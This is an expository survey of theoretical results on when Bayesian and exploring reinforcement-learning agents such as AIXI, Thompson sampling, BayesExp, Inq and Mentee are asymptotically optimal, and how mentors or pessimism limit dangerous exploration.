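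Hutter uses the same idea for ergodic Markov decision processes. His comparison policy ignores the past, explores afresh for a slowly growing number of cycles, and then follows the best policy for its new estimates. If the ratio of successive discount weights tends to 1, this argument shows that the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimizing for every countable class of these processes. The ratio tends to 1 for $1/t^2$ but not for geometric discounting. Hutter describes the agent as the first purely Bayesian policy with this property, since earlier policies relied on hand-crafted exploration, a lifespan fixed in advance or geometric discounting.

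If the premise is proved for every possible history, there is no need to work out what the Bayesian will do. If the premise fails for some histories, the result can depend on the prior. In the example of the pit and the garden, a Bayesian whose prior makes it leave the ledge at step 10 ends up with a gap of 0 in both environments, while one whose prior makes it stay has a permanent gap in the garden. The result of the finite-lifespan theorem does not depend on the prior, because its premise concerns only the class.

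## When a Bayes-optimal agent stops learning

Hutter's theorems guarantee that the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds if other policies do well in every environment in the class. When that premise fails, the agent can permanently stop exploring while a better reward is still within reach. This can happen even if there are no traps and the agent never rules out the better environment.

### When a test is not worth its price

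Suppose the right lever always pays 0.5. The left lever pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, so one pull settles which, and the agent gives the first possibility weight $p$. Under geometric discounting, the next reward carries a share $1-\gamma$ of the remaining discount weight. An agent that never pulls the left lever has a value of 0.5. An agent that tests it gets 1 forever with probability $p$. Otherwise it loses one cycle's reward and returns to the right lever, so its expected value is $p+(1-p)\gamma/2$. The test is worthwhile only if

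$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

The threshold is 1/11 for $\gamma=0.9$, 1/101 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 1/1001 for $\gamma=0.999$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.005$, the agent pulls the right lever forever. The right lever gives 0.5 whatever the left lever gives, so pulling it never changes $p$, and under geometric discounting the calculation is the same at every step. If the left lever gives 1, the agent misses half of the attainable reward in every cycle.

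A growing horizon makes the agent more willing to test over time. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the next reward carries only $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight, so a single test uses up a smaller share of that weight as $t$ grows. Under these weights, the agent with $p=0.005$ tests the left lever at about step 400.

An agent that does test may still stop too soon. Suppose now that the left lever pays 0 at first but may start paying 1 at some unknown step and continue forever. The prior gives probability 1/2 that it never starts and $1/(2k(k+1))$ that it starts at step $k$. After a failed pull at step $s$, the posterior probability that the lever will start paying at some later step is $1/(s+2)$.

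With $\gamma=0.9$, after a failed pull at step 10, the cases in which the lever starts to pay later have a total weight of 1/12. This is below the threshold of 1/11, so another test would not be worthwhile even if the lever had already started to pay in all of them. The agent therefore never pulls the left lever again after a failure at step 10 or later. If the lever starts to pay after the agent's last test, the agent never finds out.

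This prior gives every starting date positive weight, and the agent would still eventually stop testing if the weights were changed. The weights have a finite sum, so the total weight of the dates after step $s$ tends to 0 as $s$ grows. With a fixed discount factor, a test is worthwhile only if the remaining weight is above a fixed minimum, and repeated failures eventually push the weight below that minimum.

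### Orseau's theorem

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. As Lattimore and Hutter report, he proved that no Bayesian agent with a static prior, one updated only by Bayes' rule, is even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. Orseau returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

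*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the 2013 result for every class that contains all computable environments and for every computable discount. For each Bayes-optimal policy, the class contains an environment in which, with probability 1, the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value is exactly 1/2 from some step on. The policy therefore fails the strong, weak and in-mean criteria.

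The proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. One action pays 1/2 each time. The other leads into a corridor where every reward is 0, and the agent returns to the start when it reaches the end. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor is just long enough to cover all but $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. With weights $0.99^t$, the corridor lasts 459 cycles at step 100 and 1,375 cycles at step 1,000,000. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, it lasts 9,900 cycles at step 100. A longer horizon doesn't reduce the share of remaining discounted reward that the agent loses by entering, because the corridor lengthens with it. The environment must calculate these lengths, so the discount must be computable.

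Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Each time, its true value would be at most $1/t$. Since its estimates of its own value converge to the truth, its expected value at those moments would tend to 0. But $\mu$ is deterministic and consistent with everything observed, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$. In $\mu$ the agent could have stayed out of the corridor and collected 1/2 per cycle. Its best expected value is therefore always at least $w(\mu)/2$, which contradicts the convergence to 0.

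For example, if $w(\mu)$ is 1/1,000, the agent always has a plan with an expected value of at least 0.0005. Once its estimate of its own value is accurate to within 0.0001, it cannot enter the corridor after step 2,500.

Let $t_0$ be a step after the agent has left the corridor for the last time. Let $\nu$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ before $t_0$, but in which the exploratory action gives reward 1 in every cycle from $t_0$ on. The agent has the same history in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it never takes that action again and collects 1/2 per cycle when it could collect 1. A program for $\nu$ needs only the number $t_0$, so $\nu$ is computable even if the agent is not. The agent's prior also gives $\nu$ positive weight.

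The theorem applies to every prior that gives each environment in the class positive weight, although the environment in which the agent fails depends on the prior. The proof requires $w(\mu)>0$, so it doesn't apply to a countable prior that leaves $\mu$ out.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent settles on a strategy because it no longer expects further exploration to gain more reward than it loses, and it cannot notice later changes in the environment that only exploration would reveal. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against immediate reward in a principled way.

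AIXI therefore does not always converge to optimal behaviour, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is wrong to count self-optimization among AIXI's properties. No policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments, and Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI also fails the asymptotic criteria that do not penalize an agent for falling into traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls the self-optimizing theorem "a source of great confusion", which may help explain the mistake.

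### What other learners can do in the same class

If every learner failed in this class, Orseau's result would reveal little about Bayesian planning in particular. Lattimore and Hutter therefore asked what any policy can achieve across all deterministic computable environments.

They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discount. Given a program that computes the policy, one can write an environment that runs it after every history and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy takes. The policy then receives 0 in every cycle, although any other action would have received 1.

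With geometric discounting, however, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all environments in the class and uses the first one consistent with its history as its model. It usually follows the optimal policy for that model, but at each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps. The share of time spent exploring shrinks toward zero. With natural logarithms, about 100 of the first million actions are random.

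The model changes only finitely often, because each change moves the agent further down the list and nothing ever contradicts the true environment. Suppose the final model's optimal policy did worse in the true environment than the truly optimal policy, by some fixed average amount. Then at the start of infinitely many bursts, the agent could refute the model by following the truly optimal policy for $h+1$ steps, where $h$ is fixed. With two actions, a random burst matches that policy with probability $2^{-(h+1)}$. This probability stays the same, so some burst would eventually refute the model, which contradicts the assumption that it was final.

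Although $h$ stays fixed while the bursts grow, they can take a very long time to reach length $h$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an average shortfall of 0.4, the argument uses $h=22$. Bursts of that length begin only after about 3.6 billion steps, and a random one succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 8 million.

This agent is not computable, because no program can always find the first environment consistent with a history. It also randomises, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility results for the strong and weak criteria hold only for deterministic policies. Indeed, Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a policy that meets the strong criterion in all computable environments, including random ones, provided the agent's horizon is bounded.

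| Kind of policy | Discount | Criterion | Can it succeed in every deterministic computable environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Any computable | Strong | No |
| Deterministic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | Weak | No |
| Deterministic and computable | Any | Weak | No |
| Randomised | Geometric | Weak | Yes |
| Randomised | Bounded horizon | Strong | Yes |
| Bayes-optimal, with positive weight on every environment | Any computable | Strong or weak | No |

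The last row follows from Orseau's argument, because his environments $\mu$ and $\nu$ are both deterministic and computable. With geometric discounting, this class therefore has a weakly asymptotically optimal learner, but a Bayes-optimal policy whose prior gives every environment positive weight is never weakly asymptotically optimal. By Hutter's theorem, Bayes-optimal planning succeeds whenever a self-optimizing learner exists, but the corresponding claim for weak asymptotic optimality is false.

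Unlike the other criterion, self-optimization in Hutter's discounted sense requires good performance after every history. Lattimore and Hutter note that their agent cannot be modified to achieve this, because it "must be allowed to choose its actions itself". Its success depends on its own exploration, and a Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to explore the same way if, under its prior, it expects to lose more reward than it gains.

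### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem shows that every such prior fails in some environment. Leike and Hutter proved that some priors do far worse. For any computable policy, even a foolish one, they construct a prior that covers all of AIXI's environments and makes the agent follow that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as always pulling the left lever, and a threshold $\varepsilon$, such as 0.01. Take any universal mixture $\xi$, meaning a mixture that gives every environment in AIXI's class positive weight. Now define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first departure from $\pi$, every reward is 0 forever. Since $\xi$ belongs to AIXI's class and $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to the class too. The new mixture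 is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This mixture is still universal because $\xi$ gives every environment a positive weight. The weights sum to less than 1, which the definition allows. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights of the two parts are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.99 and 0.01.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has the history $h$. Both parts gave the same probability to everything it saw, so their relative weights are still 0.99 and 0.01, however long the history. If the agent continues with $\pi$, its expected value is $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ under both parts. If it departs, its expected value is 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so on average it is at most

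$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon .$$

Whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)>\varepsilon$, the action of $\pi$ is therefore the only Bayes-optimal one. Suppose the left lever gives an average reward of 0.02 and the right lever always gives 1. Once the agent's estimate for the left lever is close to 0.02, the agent has no reason to switch. A single pull of the right lever would refute $\nu$, which allows no reward after a departure from $\pi$, but the weight on $\nu$ stops the agent from trying it. If the left lever gave no reward, the agent's expected value would eventually fall below $\varepsilon$. The agent would then have little to lose and might try the right lever.

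Leike and Hutter use this construction to make AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$ almost perfectly. Only finitely many histories are possible in the first $k$ steps, and the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is positive after each of them. If the threshold is set below the smallest of these values, AIXI follows $\pi$ for all $k$ steps. If later steps carry less than 1 per cent of the discount weight, AIXI's value from the start is within 0.01 of the value of $\pi$ in every environment. With $\gamma=0.99$, 460 steps are enough. For an agent with a finite lifespan, $\pi$ doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can list all its actions.

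This can make AIXI worse than chance at a simple task. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each error, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior then earns an average of 1/3, whereas random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI can also get stuck on any lever with a positive expected payoff.

AIXI still succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. When $\pi$ is about to make a predictable error, such an agent expects almost nothing from following it, so the threat of losing all later rewards has no effect. Leike and Hutter note that Hutter's result for ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon also holds. An agent whose prior covers only these processes cannot believe in a permanent punishment, because none of them contains one. But AIXI can get stuck even in an ergodic Markov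 decision process, because its prior also covers many other environments.

For finite lifespans, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which all policies are equally good. With two levers and one cycle, it gives equal weight to each environment and to a copy with the levers swapped, so the agent expects the same reward from both levers. For a lifespan of $m$ cycles, it gives equal weight to all $2^m$ ways of swapping or not swapping the levers in each cycle. The agent therefore learns nothing in one cycle about which lever to prefer in the next. If the lifespan increases while the prior stays fixed, the theorem no longer applies.

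### A bounded cost for prediction but not for action

AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor, which mixes over all computable processes, both use priors that depend on the length of programs, and so on the universal machine that runs them. One machine can run another's programs if a compiler is put in front of them to translate them. If the compiler is $c$ bits long, the shortest version of any program grows by at most $c$ bits. Changing the machine therefore changes the bound on the predictor's total errors by only a constant, even if the data continues forever.

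The dogmatic mixture shows why no such result holds for agents. Since $\xi'$ gives every history at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the probability that $\xi$ gives it, a predictor that uses $\xi'$ instead of $\xi$ loses at most $\log(2/\varepsilon)$ additional bits in total, or about 7.6 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. But an agent that makes the same change can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two mixtures give the same probabilities for the next percept. They differ only in what they predict after a departure from $\pi$, and the agent never tests those predictions.

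Such priors can remain even if we require that a machine and an ordinary reference machine can each simulate the other with a short compiler. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs with only $\lceil\log(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ additional bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. For the reference machine to simulate the dogmatic machine, the compiler needs a description of the reference machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant number of bits. If $\pi$ is as simple as always pulling the left lever, its description adds very little. Leike and Hutter also point out that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

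### The best use of the agent's beliefs

A defender of Bayes-optimality can reply that the agent makes no mistake given its beliefs. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a weight of 0.005 on a better lever, testing that lever has an expected value of about 0.4975, compared with 0.5 for not testing, so the agent would do worse on average over the possibilities it considers if it explored. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* takes this view of its own negative result, describing AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one".

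*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argues that where destruction is a recurring possibility, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that stops exploring because the risk seems too high may therefore be acting sensibly, even though it is not asymptotically optimal.

I think this reply is right about the decision but leaves the prior undefended.

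The same reasoning would justify the behavior of the agent that predicts only a third of the bits correctly. If it is almost certain that any departure from its policy ends all reward, then following the policy is its best choice given that belief. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper, one of the paper's authors concedes that how much a Bayesian explores and learns "all depends on its prior", and that almost all policies are Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Calling a policy Bayes-optimal without naming the prior therefore rules out very little.

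The agent also cannot rely on experience to correct a bad prior. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent does not explore enough to lose its prior's bias. The prior would have to be good from the start, and giving every computable environment some weight is not enough to make it so. Participants in another online discussion, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, consider whether a more specific prior would be good enough, and one asks for a definition of it.

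In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural universal machines, from which such a prior might come. He looked for a stationary distribution over universal machines, meaning one that stays the same when machines simulate one another with probabilities that depend on the lengths of their compilers. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because what counts as optimal depends on the choice of machine.

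## Bayesian learners that explore

A learner can update a countable prior by Bayes' rule without choosing the actions that maximise expected reward under it. Several learners of this kind are asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, where Bayes-optimal policies can stop exploring too early. These learners keep testing possibilities that a Bayes-optimal agent would consider too unlikely to justify the reward lost by testing them. This exploration also means that they eventually try actions that may do permanent damage.

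### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues adapted Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, to general environments. The agent samples one environment from its posterior, so an environment with weight 0.2 has a 20 per cent chance of being drawn. It then follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, the stretch of time that contains all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight. After that, it samples again. $\varepsilon_t$ decreases to 0 over time.

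This agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments and every prior that assigns each environment positive weight. The only condition on the discount is that its sum is finite, and the horizon may grow at any rate.

In the earlier example of a late-paying lever, the right lever always pays 0.5, and the left lever pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, if it ever starts. With $\gamma=0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the left lever again after a failure at step 10 or later. Suppose a Thompson sampling agent last pulled the left lever at step 100 and got 0, and the lever starts to pay at step 101. The later starting steps have a total weight of 1/102, which does not change while the agent pulls the right lever. About one draw in 102 therefore gives a later starting step, and the agent pulls the left lever if that step comes before the next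 draw.

With $\varepsilon_t=0.01$, each draw determines the agent's actions for 44 steps. On average, the agent discovers the better lever after about 110 draws, or 4,800 steps. It then pulls that lever forever, because all the environments still possible have the same optimal policy.

If the left lever never gives a reward, the agent never stops testing it. Each test can lose up to 22 in reward, because the agent follows the drawn policy for all 44 steps even though the first 0 refutes the hypothesis behind it. But a test that fails at step $s$ reduces the weight of later dates to $1/(s+2)$, so the agent makes only a few tests in the first million steps. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value tends to 0, but the gap itself does not, because it returns to nearly 0.5 at the start of infinitely many tests. Thompson sampling is therefore not strongly asymptotically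 optimal, as Leike and colleagues proved with a similar class. They left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, although *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists it as such.

### Why random draws are enough

The posterior weight of the true environment $\mu$ stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the agent draws $\mu$ infinitely often and becomes familiar with its optimal policy. The same holds for every environment $\nu$ that keeps some minimum weight $w_{\min}$. The agent draws $\nu$ twice in a row with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$, and two consecutive draws cover a full horizon from any step in the first block. Let $\pi_T$ be the agent's policy, $\pi^*_\nu$ the optimal policy for $\nu$, and $D$ the total variation distance between forecasts up to the horizon. For any environment $\rho$,

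$$D(\mu^{\pi^*_\nu},\rho^{\pi^*_\nu})\le\frac{1}{w_{\min}^2}\,D(\mu^{\pi_T},\rho^{\pi_T}).$$

The right-hand side becomes small for nearly all environments the agent is likely to draw, because a Bayesian's forecasts about its own policy converge to the truth. Eventually a drawn environment $\rho$ and the true one nearly agree about the consequences of both $\pi^*_\mu$ and $\pi^*_\rho$. If their values for these two policies differ by at most $\delta$, then

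$$V^*_\mu\le V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho+\delta\le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho+\delta\le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu+2\delta .$$

The drawn policy is therefore within $2\delta$ of the best. For a minimum weight of 0.01, the factor $1/w_{\min}^2$ is 10,000. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

Sublinear regret requires more, since regret counts losses from the start. By the earlier theorem of Leike and colleagues, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and never increase, the horizon grows more slowly than $t$, and the harm from past mistakes vanishes in the environment. If the horizon grows, every weakly communicating process with finitely many states meets the last condition, even if the agent cannot see the state.

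Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward while exploring. Suppose one lever always gives reward 0.995, and exactly one of 1,000 other levers gives 1 while the rest give 0. With $\gamma=0.99$ and equal prior weights on which lever gives 1, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe lever and gets 5 less reward over 1,000 steps than the best lever would give. A Thompson sampling agent that redraws after every pull gets 0 about 500 times on average before it finds the best lever.

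A Thompson sampling agent can also behave almost identically to a Bayes-optimal one. AIXI's class contains its own mixture $\xi$, so a prior can give $\xi$ a weight of 0.99. This weight never changes, so the Thompson sampling agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99 per cent of its draws. The remaining draws provide the exploration that a purely Bayes-optimal agent lacks.

### Exploring for information

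BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, explores in order to learn which environment it is in. It measures information gain by how far its posterior moves. If further experience $h'$ follows the history $h$, the gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hh')\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}.$$

The agent normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When some policy's expected information gain exceeds a threshold, the agent instead follows the most informative policy for one horizon. The threshold falls towards 0 over time.

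In the lever example, if a pull fails at step 100, a single pull much later has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits, so BayesExp tests the lever again once the threshold is below that. If a pull fails at step 10,000, the expected gain from a later pull is only about 0.0015 bits, so BayesExp waits until the threshold is much lower.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in countable classes of random environments if the prior has finite entropy and the horizon grows more slowly than $t$. The entropy, which is the prior's average of $\log(1/w(\nu))$, limits how much information the agent can expect to gain over its lifetime, so informative policies become rarer. When no policy's expected information gain exceeds the threshold, the agent can predict the results of every policy well, including those it has no reason to follow.

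Thompson sampling explores only policies that are optimal in some environment. If a third lever never gives reward but pulling it reveals which lever is best, a Thompson sampling agent never pulls it, while BayesExp does. But BayesExp also gives up reward for information that is irrelevant to future reward.

### Inq

Cohen and colleagues designed Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", to be strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq also follows the Bayes-optimal policy by default and explores for information, but it never commits itself to a long exploration. For every length $m$, it works out the $m$-step plan, or expedition, with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it takes the next action of the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago with probability

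$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Bigr\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information gain expected when that expedition began, and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

Inq completes an expedition only if it chooses that expedition at every step. For a three-step expedition, each choice has a probability of at most 1/36, so the probability of completing it is at most 1 in 46,656. Thompson sampling's gap keeps returning because the agent commits to a whole block of actions. Inq instead chooses again at every step, so its chance of exploring at any moment can tend to 0 while it still completes enough expeditions to learn.

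The theorem requires that the true environment belong to the class and have positive weight, that the prior have finite entropy, and that the horizon be bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. For the class of computable environments, Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$. The factor $1+\varepsilon$ makes the entropy finite.

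Let $\rho_m(t)$ be the probability of starting the best $m$-step expedition at step $t$. Inq completes it with probability $\rho_m(t)^m$, and the total information it can expect to gain is at most the entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Cohen and colleagues derive

$$\mathbf E_\mu\sum_{t}\rho_m(t)^{m+1}\;\le\;\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} .$$

The sum is finite, so $\rho_m(t)$ tends to 0, which can happen only if even the most informative expedition would give Inq almost no new information. Inq's forecasts for every $m$-step plan are then close to the truth. Because the horizon is bounded, some fixed $m$ covers nearly all the discounted reward.

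The bound does not imply fast learning. With 1,000 equally likely environments, the entropy is about 10 bits. For $m=3$ and $\eta=1$, the bound is 30,000, so $\rho_3$ could stay at its maximum of 1/36 for 50 billion steps without violating it. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of the agent on square grids with a single source of reward. It did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp on 10 × 10 grids, and better than Thompson sampling on 20 × 20 grids. They suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

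### Predicting returns instead of environments

*A Model-Free Universal AI* presents AIQI, a Bayesian learner with a prior over "return-predictors" rather than environments. Each predictor gives probabilities for the agent's discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, given the history and the next action. AIQI acts at random with a fixed probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

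The agent learns the return from an action only $H$ steps later. AIQI therefore uses $N\ge H$ mixtures in rotation and gives each one the returns from every $N$th step. By the time a mixture predicts again, its previous return is known.

AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that its gap eventually stays below any given level above $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires a $\tau$ of at most 0.001, a return horizon of 66 steps, at least 1,000 levels for the return, and a rotation of at least 104 steps. Each mixture must also give positive weight to the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This "grain of truth" condition is circular because AIQI's policy depends on its mixtures.

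Under this condition, the predicted returns converge to the true ones. AIQI then almost always takes the action that is best given that it continues with its current policy. To get from the best single action to the best policy, the proof adds up the possible one-step improvements over the next $L$ steps and bounds everything later by $\gamma^L$. The predictions must also be accurate after sequences of actions that AIQI takes only by chance. With two actions and the settings above, the proof's bound applies only once the forecast error falls to about $10^{-129}$.

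AIQI learns only from its own behaviour. If it instead learns from a history that another policy generated, it may choose the actions that would be best if that policy resumed control. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can then fail even if a self-optimizing policy exists.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a mixture over environments and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will then behave as $\zeta$ predicts, so it does not plan its later actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

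*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value under the mixture environment converges to AIXI's if its classes are rich enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to belong to its class of policies. Another assumption, called "off-policy sensibility", is criticised as unjustified in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Even with these assumptions, the result only compares Self-AIXI with AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal itself.

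*A Model-Free Universal AI* fixes the result by making Self-AIXI act at random with a fixed probability. If the true environment and the agent's own policy have positive weight, the modified agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value in that environment, where $\varepsilon$ depends on the rate of random actions. The proof does not assume off-policy sensibility.

### Why an optimal explorer tries everything

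To be optimal in every computable environment, an agent must try every dangerous action. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves this under the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays at least some fixed amount below its maximum of 1.

An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. By the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or is not accessible infinitely often. This applies to the agent's own destruction, and the paper calls an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring that about.

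The proof first shows that the agent tries every action in every recurring situation infinitely often. Suppose it takes some action in a recurring situation only seven times. Another computable environment is identical until the agent takes that action an eighth time, after which every reward is 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value in that environment stays below 1 by some margin, even though taking the action again would secure the maximum. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. An induction extends the argument from single actions to sequences of any fixed length. If one such sequence destroys the agent with probability at least 0.01 each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004 per cent.

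A version of the result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive share of all steps. The paper adds that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven assumption. It gives an example from one author's childhood, when he thought he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he could not rule out that he was constantly missing something valuable.

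The theorem does not establish when the disaster would occur, and an event can become inaccessible for harmless reasons. The proof also requires the class to include environments in which a dangerous action leads to permanent maximum reward. If a designer excludes those environments, the proof no longer applies, but justifying the exclusion requires prior knowledge.

### Deferring to a mentor

One reply is to accept a weaker guarantee and have a mentor guide exploration. The same paper introduces Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. If the horizon is bounded and Mentee's priors have finite entropy and include the true environment and the mentor's policy, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring tends to 0.

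In a test on 10 × 10 grids, each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than all three, and better than its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. It can still enter a trap when it acts on its own, because it then maximises expected reward under beliefs that may be wrong.

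Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that plans for the worst case. It takes the environments with the highest posterior weights until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$, then follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h),$$

where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of environments it has taken. Suppose the agent is on the ledge at step 10, with weight 0.6 on the garden and 0.4 on the pit. With $\beta=0.5$, it considers only the garden and goes through the door. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers both, so the worst case is 0 if it leaves and 0.5 if it stays, and it stays.

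The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by drawing an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. It asks when the sampled mentor's value in the sampled environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is 0. If discounting is geometric and the agent's rewards never fall below some positive number, the agent's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and its requests become rare. This holds for any countable classes of environments and mentors that contain the true ones.

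Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with a suitable class and a high enough $\beta$, the agent is very unlikely ever to cause a given kind of event for the first time, though the mentor may still cause it. The designer has to set an upper bound on the computation needed to recognise the event, but does not have to describe it. The drawback is that the agent may stay on the ledge forever when the garden is real, unless the mentor shows it the way.

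### Advice about irreversible actions

An adviser can also make low regret possible when there are traps. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers a finite set of hypotheses, each made up of a finite-state Markov decision process and a policy for the adviser. Under every hypothesis, the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon>0$.

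The agent uses Thompson sampling over these hypotheses. Before it acts, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action is safe under all of them. If not, the agent lets the adviser act and updates its posterior. It discards hypotheses whose weight has fallen below a threshold, because otherwise a very unlikely danger could make it keep deferring to the adviser.

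In Hutter's two-environment trap, for instance, action 1 is safe under one hypothesis and fatal under the other. For each action, there is a hypothesis under which the adviser would never take it, so the agent delegates. The adviser's first action reveals the environment, so a single request is enough to solve a problem in which no agent can do well on its own.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kosoy bounds the regret by a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of requests is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the regret bound falls by a factor of about 3.2 and the number of requests rises by the same factor. The regret is measured from the start, so it includes any loss from entering a trap. But the result requires that the agent know $\gamma$ in advance and that the adviser never make a fatal mistake.

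### Where the proofs use countability

Most of these proofs compare the true environment with the mixture. If $X$ is a non-negative quantity, such as the sum in the bound for Inq, then

$$w(\mu)\,\mathbf E_\mu[X]\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathbf E_\nu[X]=\mathbf E_\xi[X].$$

Dividing by $w(\mu)$ gives a bound for the true environment if its weight is positive. A prior can give every member of a class positive weight only if the class is countable. AIQI needs the same property for return-predictors, and Self-AIXI needs it for both environments and policies.

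The proof for Thompson sampling uses countability a second time, because it needs a finite set of environments that holds nearly all of the posterior and in which the smallest weight is positive. Leike and colleagues note that uncountable classes would require different methods. Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on the related fact that the limits of the posterior weights sum to 1, so no weight keeps shifting to later and later environments in the list.

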